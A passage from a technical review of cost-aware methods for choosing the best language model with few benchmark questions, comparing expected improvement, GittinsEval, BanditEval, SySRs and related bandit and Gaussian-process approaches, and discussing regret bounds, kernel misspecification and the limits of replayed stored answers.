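$$\tfrac12\ln\det\!\Big(I_2+\sum_i n_i\,\mathbf a_i\mathbf a_i^{\top}\Big)=\tfrac12\big[\ln(1+\lambda_1)+\ln(1+\lambda_2)\big]$$

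λ₁ and λ₂ are the eigenvalues of the sum. They add up to 1,000 because each test contributes 1. The information is largest when both are 500, which gives ln 501, or about 6.

The bound on cumulative regret for upper confidence bounds is proportional to √γ_T, so the two-factor structure lowers it by a factor of 2.5. With exact tests, the structure lowers Yu and colleagues' MIU by more, from 19 to at most 1.

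This advantage shrinks quickly if the factors don't explain everything. If two equally important factors account for 90% of the variance and the other 10% is specific to each model, γ_T is about 22, because 1,000 tests are enough to learn a lot about these individual differences too. The advantage is also smaller with few tests. For twelve tests of twelve models with η = 0.8, as in the web benchmark, γ_T is 5.6 if the models are unrelated and at most 2.3 with two factors, so the bound falls by a factor of only about 1.6.

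For n models of unit variance, γ_T is at most (n/2) ln(1 + T/(nη²)), so on any finite list it grows only logarithmically with T, whatever the kernel. For large T, the exponent of T in the regret bound is therefore 1/2 for upper confidence bounds and 3/4 for EI, and the assumed similarity between models changes only the factor multiplying that power of T.

For a fixed set of scores, γ_T also affects the width of the confidence intervals. In the standard proof for upper confidence bounds, with a 5% chance of failure, the interval after 1,000 tests extends (B + 9.2) posterior standard deviations to each side if the 20 models are unrelated, and (B + 4.3) with two factors. With data thinning, it extends (B + 3.7) standard deviations in both cases, but the doubled noise makes each standard deviation larger.

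### When the kernel is wrong

The evaluator can make a bound look better by assuming more similarity, but the assumption may be false. The next table uses the two o4-mini settings again, with a prior standard deviation of 10 points and η = 8 points. It shows the information from testing each setting once, and the norm of the scores if both are 8.1 points above expectations or if one is 8.1 above and the other 8.1 below.

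| Assumed correlation | Information | Norm, both above | Norm, one above and one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 5.1 |

Raising the assumed correlation from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the information by only 8%, but doubles the norm if the scores turn out to differ. The constant τ(B)/τ(−B) in the bounds for exact tests then rises from about 1,500 to nearly 200 million. Assuming too little similarity raises the bound much less here.

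The same applies to continuous settings. Bull proves in a lemma that using length scales half as long as they should be multiplies the norm by at most 2^(d/2) for d settings, which is 2 for two settings and 16 for eight. Assuming too much smoothness can be worse. Scarlett and colleagues point out that a function exactly equal to zero outside a limited region has an infinite norm under the squared-exponential kernel, so no bound based on that norm applies. Bull left open how to optimise a function whose smoothness is unknown.

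Vazquez and Bect (2007), in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm*, proved that with a fixed kernel and under mild conditions, EI's tests eventually come arbitrarily close to every point. This holds both for functions of finite norm and for almost all functions drawn from the process.

This can fail when the software estimates the prior variance from the scores. In Bull's counterexample, the function is constant over whole intervals, so repeated equal scores drive the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance towards zero, and the rule stops exploring before it finds the optimum. Such functions have probability zero under the Gaussian process. Bull accepts that they may be hard to optimise but argues that a good rule should still find their optimum.

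Bull's repair leaves out the division by the number of tests when estimating the variance. Suppose nine unrelated models have a mean score of 20%, with a root-mean-square deviation of 1 point, and the best of them scored 21%. Maximum likelihood estimates the standard deviation of the next model's score at 1 point, which gives an EI of 0.08 points. Bull's estimate is √9 = 3 points, which gives an EI of 0.76 points. An evaluator who stops when EI falls below half a point would stop under the first estimate and continue under the second. On a finite list with exact tests, an evaluator who keeps choosing by EI will eventually test the best model, because tested models have an EI of zero. But the evaluator could still stop too early or test the best model last.

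For each function, the repaired rule converges at the same rates as with a fixed kernel, but these rates don't hold uniformly over all functions of a given norm. No estimate could do much better, because a function can look flat in every test so far and still have a peak elsewhere.

A sample covariance matrix estimated from eight past tasks has a rank of at most seven, however many models it covers. Using it for 20 models therefore assumes that seven factors explain every score. After exact tests of seven suitable models, the evaluator's posterior standard deviation for the other 13 would be zero. The γ_T calculated from this matrix for the 1,000 tests would also be at most about 17, even if the models were unrelated and the true value was 39. Adding some model-specific variance to the diagonal prevents this false certainty, but the evaluator has to decide how much to add.

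The experiments described earlier show little about how much such errors matter. Yu and colleagues saved time with covariances learned from only eight past users, but they did not compare kernels. Re-estimating the kernel after each result helped in Riegler and colleagues' runs, but those runs began with evenly spread tests, which made a misleading early estimate less likely than in a search that starts with one or two models.

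## Does the rule suit the evaluation of language models?

Expected improvement treats each test as a single step that has cost c(x) and produces a score. But a language-model benchmark is a list of questions, and the evaluator can stop after any of them. So at each step the evaluator chooses both which candidate to test and how many questions to ask.

Stopping early saves the most testing on weak candidates. If two candidates have true accuracies of 80% and 50%, the standard error of the gap between them is about 10 points after 40 questions each, so a 30-point gap leaves almost no doubt about which is better. If the accuracies are 80% and 78%, the gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 3,300 questions each.

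### What a few questions are worth

Candidate C from the earlier example has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the incumbent scores 0.80. A full test of 1,000 questions has an EI of 0.0083. The average of B pass-or-fail answers has a noise variance of at most 1/(4B), so 100 questions would typically move C's posterior mean by about 0.09. Counting only the chance that they lift C's mean above 0.80, those 100 questions have an EI of about 0.006, roughly 70% of the full test's EI at a tenth of the cost.

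A batch of eight questions has zero EI here, because even eight correct answers would raise C's estimate only to about 0.77. A series of such batches could still be worth running, but a rule that looks only one batch ahead does not account for this.

Planning ahead also changes which candidates are worth testing. Suppose the full test of C has a price of 0.01. Running it all at once is not worthwhile, because its EI is only 0.0083. The evaluator can instead ask 100 questions for 0.001 and ask the other 900 only if C's estimate is then above about 0.78, which happens 19% of the time. The average price falls to 0.0027, while the average improvement falls only to about 0.0075, so testing C becomes worthwhile.

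### An index for tests bought in batches

GittinsEval, which Xie and colleagues published in September 2026, extends this reasoning to many batches. It gives every candidate the same independent normal prior, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the general version. It models the average score on each batch of B questions as normal with noise variance η² = 1/(4B).

To value a candidate, imagine that the evaluator already has a model that scores g. The evaluator can keep that model or pay for another batch of questions to the candidate. Let L be the number of batches in the whole benchmark, μ_n the candidate's posterior mean after n batches, and c the cost of a batch. The value of the best plan is then

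$$V_L(\mu_L;g)=\max(\mu_L,\,g),\qquad V_n(\mu_n;g)=\max\big\{g,\;-\lambda c+\mathbb{E}[V_{n+1}(\mu_{n+1};g)]\big\}$$

The index is the lowest g at which stopping is at least as good as running another batch. If the whole benchmark is one batch, the index solves EI(x; g) = λc, the equation for the Pandora's-box index. At a price of 0.01, C's index is 0.79 if the benchmark must be run all at once and about 0.87 if the evaluator can pause after 100 questions.

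A batch moves the posterior mean by a random amount with variance v²/(v + η²), where v is the current posterior variance. Since this variance does not depend on the mean, the index is the posterior mean plus a term that depends only on the batch count and the prior, noise and cost. Xie and colleagues compute these terms in advance, so choosing the next batch takes very little computation.

The evaluator keeps testing the candidate with the highest index, and stops when that candidate has already answered every question. If scores are normally distributed and candidates are independent, this strategy provably maximises the expected final score minus the priced cost, among strategies that recommend a fully tested candidate.

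That last condition matters because an evaluator can save a lot by recommending a candidate that has answered only some of the questions. The theorem does not cover such recommendations, the rounding in the precomputed table, or testing past the stopping point, all of which occur in the experiments.

At any moment, GittinsEval recommends the candidate with the highest posterior mean minus one posterior standard deviation. Under the general prior, an untested candidate scores about 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A candidate with a mean of 0.40 after about 90 questions scores 0.35, so it is recommended over the untested one. Ranking by posterior mean alone would put the untested candidate first.

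If the prior were right, the plain mean would give the lowest expected regret, so the deduction mainly protects against an optimistic prior. In one run on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the recommendation changed 139 times without the deduction and 38 times with it, and average regret fell from 4.8 points to 2.9. With a prior mean of 0.2, which suited that benchmark better, the deduction hardly changed average regret (3.1 and 3.2 points).

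### How it compared with expected improvement

Xie and colleagues used stored answers to four benchmarks: GSM8K, PIQA (physical common sense), AlpacaEval (following instructions) and 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each GSM8K or PIQA candidate is one of 11 models with a particular prompt, temperature and length limit. Each MMLU subject has 1,500 candidates, made by pairing 15 models with 100 prompt templates.

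Each method had a budget of 10% of the full cost of asking every candidate every question. GittinsEval often came close to zero simple regret after spending 1–2% of the full cost. On GSM8K with equal costs, 1% is 1,220 answers, or an average of ten per candidate. With λ = 0.0001, GittinsEval's stopping rule typically ended the search at 1–10% of the full cost.

The comparison included the Pandora's-box index, which selects whole tests. Xie and colleagues also ran log EI with equal costs and log EI per unit cost with unequal ones, but left out those curves because the regret trends resembled the index's. The index's results are therefore the best available guide to how EI did, as there are no separate figures for EI.

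On GSM8K, PIQA and AlpacaEval, GittinsEval reached low regret at much lower cost than the index did. On MMLU, the index sometimes had slightly lower regret, mainly in subjects with few questions. The table shows what the budget covers when all candidates cost the same.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Questions | Full tests within the budget | Of which chosen at random | Answers per candidate if spread evenly |
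|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 122 | 1,000 | 12 | 6 | 100 |
| PIQA | 103 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| AlpacaEval | 152 | 805 | 15 | 8 | 80 |
| A small MMLU subject | 1,500 | 100 | 150 | 75 | 10 |

If each chosen candidate takes the whole GSM8K test, the budget covers only 12 of the 122 candidates. Half of those are picked at random, so the rule chooses only about six. The same money would buy 100 answers from every candidate, enough to discard most of the weak ones.

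On a small MMLU subject, the budget covers 150 full tests, or about ten for each of the 15 models. That is probably enough for a Gaussian process to estimate which models and templates do well and to predict the rest. If the budget is instead spread evenly, each candidate gives only ten answers, so its score has a standard error of about 15 points. GittinsEval does not use one candidate's answers to predict another's.

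Running whole tests only partly explains why other methods lagged behind GittinsEval. BOHB, an older method that starts candidates on as little as 1/81 of the questions, also lagged behind it on the first three benchmarks. With equal costs, a form of Thompson sampling that tests in small batches did about as well as GittinsEval on GSM8K and PIQA, so the index may matter less there than the small batches.

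The stronger of GittinsEval's two versions also had an advantage, because it took its prior from the average scores in the same tables it was tested on. A real evaluator would have to get that information from related tasks or a separate sample.

### Using the similarity between models

GittinsEval does not use similarity, but other methods do. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024) proposes two rules under the name BanditEval. The simpler one ranks each candidate by its average score so far plus √(a/n), where n is the number of questions it has answered and a controls exploration. The rule then gives the top-ranked candidate a random new question.

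For this rule there is a guarantee. With m candidates and T answers, and a suitable value of a, the probability of picking the best candidate is at least

$$1-2Tm\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{T-m}{18H_1}\Big),\qquad H_1=\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where Δ_i is the gap between candidate i and the best candidate, i*. A rival two points behind adds 2,500 to H₁, whereas a rival 20 points behind adds only 25.

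The guarantee is far too weak to set a budget. The easiest of the six tables that Zhou and colleagues used has 154 models, 805 questions and an H₁ of 966. For the bound to rise above zero, T would have to be about 320,000, but the whole table holds only 124,000 answers. In the experiments, just under 5% of the table was enough to find the best model. At a 10% budget, the theorem's value of *a* would be about 9, whereas the experiments used 1.

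The second rule assumes that the table of answers is nearly low-rank, meaning that a few hidden factors explain most of it. With one factor, the predicted answer is a number for the candidate times a number for the question. The rule fits 64 such models, each with some answers left out at random, and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. It then tests the most promising candidate on the question whose answer is most uncertain.

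Zhou and colleagues prove no results about this version, and its measured benefit depends on the task. When the candidates were different prompts for a single model, and so had similar scores, this version saved about 10% of the full cost compared with the simpler rule. On easier tables such as AlpacaEval, the simpler rule was cheaper by 2–3% of the full cost. One factor worked better than two or five, probably because fitting more factors takes more answers.

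The choice of questions was important. A variant that used the low-rank predictions but chose questions at random did clearly worse on the mathematics prompts. EI for whole tests does not select individual questions.

Similarity can also help without a model of hidden factors. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) builds on successive rejects, a method that drops the weakest candidates round by round. SySRs tests all the remaining candidates on the same questions, so that a hard set lowers all their scores.

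In the example with accuracies of 80% and 78%, the variance of the difference on one question is 0.16 + 0.17 = 0.33 if the two models' answers are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.7, the variance falls to about 0.10, and the evaluator needs about 1,000 shared questions instead of 3,300 separate questions for each model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends paired comparisons for the same reason and applies them to every pair of models.

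SySRs has no settings to tune, and Lyu and colleagues prove guarantees for it that improve as the models become more similar. Across 15 benchmarks it had a lower average error rate than every method they compared it with, and they report that it can cut the cost of finding the best model by a factor of three.

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, however, GittinsEval generally matched or beat SySRs and BanditEval's rules at low budgets, even though it treats candidates as independent. The methods also differ in their priors, batch sizes and treatment of cost, so the comparison does not isolate the value of using similarity between candidates.

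### When accuracy is not the only goal

In *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026) let each evaluation return several scores between 0 and 1, such as accuracy and speed. They multiply a candidate's average scores together and divide by its average cost. Their rule calculates this ratio from an optimistic estimate of each score and a low estimate of the cost, then tests the candidate with the highest ratio.

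Their regret adds up, over all evaluations, the gap in this ratio between the best candidate and the one tested. With D kinds of score, a budget of B and costs between c_min and 1, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}]=O\Big(W^2\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{\log B}{\Delta_i}\Big),\qquad W=\frac{4D}{c_{\min}}+\frac{4}{c_{\min}^2}$$

where Δ_i is now the gap in the ratio. The logarithm means that regret per unit of budget goes to zero. The constant is very large, however. With two kinds of score and a tenfold range of costs, W is 480. For a candidate with a gap of 1, the proof then limits the number of wasted tests only to about 1.8 million times a logarithm.

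The rule's target may also be wrong for an evaluator. Suppose a strong model scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for speed at a cost of 1, and a weak one scores 0.4 and 0.9 at a cost of 0.1. Multiplying each model's scores and dividing by its cost gives 0.4 for the strong model and 3.6 for the weak one, so the rule would spend nearly all its budget on the weak model. That makes sense for a service that pays for every call and benefits from every answer, but an evaluator who tests once and then deploys the winner cares much less about the cost of the test.

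Xue and colleagues' other algorithm is closer to that evaluator's problem. It looks for all candidates that no other candidate beats on every score, and leaves the final trade-off to the user. It assumes the costs are known. Its probability of error falls exponentially with the budget, at a rate that depends on how expensive the candidates are and how hard they are to tell apart.

### Expected improvement for models in training

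Researchers have used EI to choose between pretrained models, for instance in Yu and colleagues' experiments on image and Azure tasks. *Quick-Tune* (2023) adapts EI to partial tests. Its user has a new set of images and wants to choose which pretrained image classifier to train further on them, and with which settings. Each candidate trains for one epoch (one pass through the training images) at a time.

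After each epoch, a statistical model predicts each candidate's result after one more epoch and how long that epoch will take. The method divides the EI of that epoch by its predicted time and continues training the candidate with the highest ratio. The predictions draw on learning curves for more than 20,000 combinations of models and settings, covering 24 pretrained models and 87 datasets. With time limits of 1, 4 or 16 hours, the method quickly found an accurate model and good settings for it.

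Looking one step ahead is more reasonable for training epochs than for benchmark questions, because an epoch usually improves the model and the user can keep the result. Eight more questions only improve the evaluator's estimate. The rule can still undervalue a candidate that learns slowly at first, because the expected gain from its next epoch may be small even if its tenth would be excellent.

*Quick-Tune* supports using EI per unit cost to choose between pretrained models, but all of its models are image classifiers. It also needed a large collection of earlier training runs, which few evaluators of new language models will have.

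### What stored answers can't show

Most of these experiments replay stored results. The researchers first collect a complete table of answers or learning curves, and each method then looks up a candidate's entry instead of running a new test. Repeating a search many times therefore takes little compute, and the researchers can calculate the regret exactly because they know the best entry.

But zero regret then means only that the method found the winner in the table. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) found that, in data calibrated to a public leaderboard, the reported winner would be the best model over all possible questions of the same kind between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task.

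The problem is worse for long lists and short tests. Suppose 1,500 candidates all have a true accuracy of 70% and answer 100 questions independently. The highest score in the table will average between 84% and 85%. A method that picks a candidate with an average score will appear to have a regret of about 15 points, although its true regret is zero. The effect is smaller for real candidates because those that share models and prompts have correlated scores, but the tables for small MMLU subjects do have 1,500 candidates and 100 questions.

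For the same reason, the winner's score overestimates its future performance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, warn that once a search has reused benchmark questions to tune prompts or programs, the winner's score may not match its performance on new data. An evaluator can avoid this by setting some questions aside and using them only to test the final choice.

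A table with one answer per question also doesn't show how much a model's answers vary between runs. An accuracy of 70% could mean that the model always gets the same 70% of questions right, or that it has a 70% chance on each. Repeating the questions would add no information in the first case and a lot in the second, but a single stored run looks the same in both. Xie and colleagues reduced this problem for GSM8K and PIQA by using five independently generated tables.

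*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this variation. Its method estimates how many prompts a system passes with more than a given probability, and at each step it repeats the prompt expected to reduce the uncertainty most. Compared with dividing runs evenly among the prompts, the method needed 43–44% fewer runs on two agent benchmarks and less than half as many on a benchmark of conversations. It gained almost nothing on harmful requests, because the model responded to nearly all of them in the same way.

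That work measures one system at a time and does not search for the best of many, so it does not show how EI or GittinsEval would perform with fresh answers. The agent benchmarks were also small, with 15 tasks and 27 questions.

Replay can also simplify costs. Xie and colleagues calculated each candidate's cost from published prices and a fixed ratio of input to output text, so every question costs the same for a given candidate. Real costs also depend on how much a model writes, so list prices can be a poor guide, as they were for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the web benchmark.
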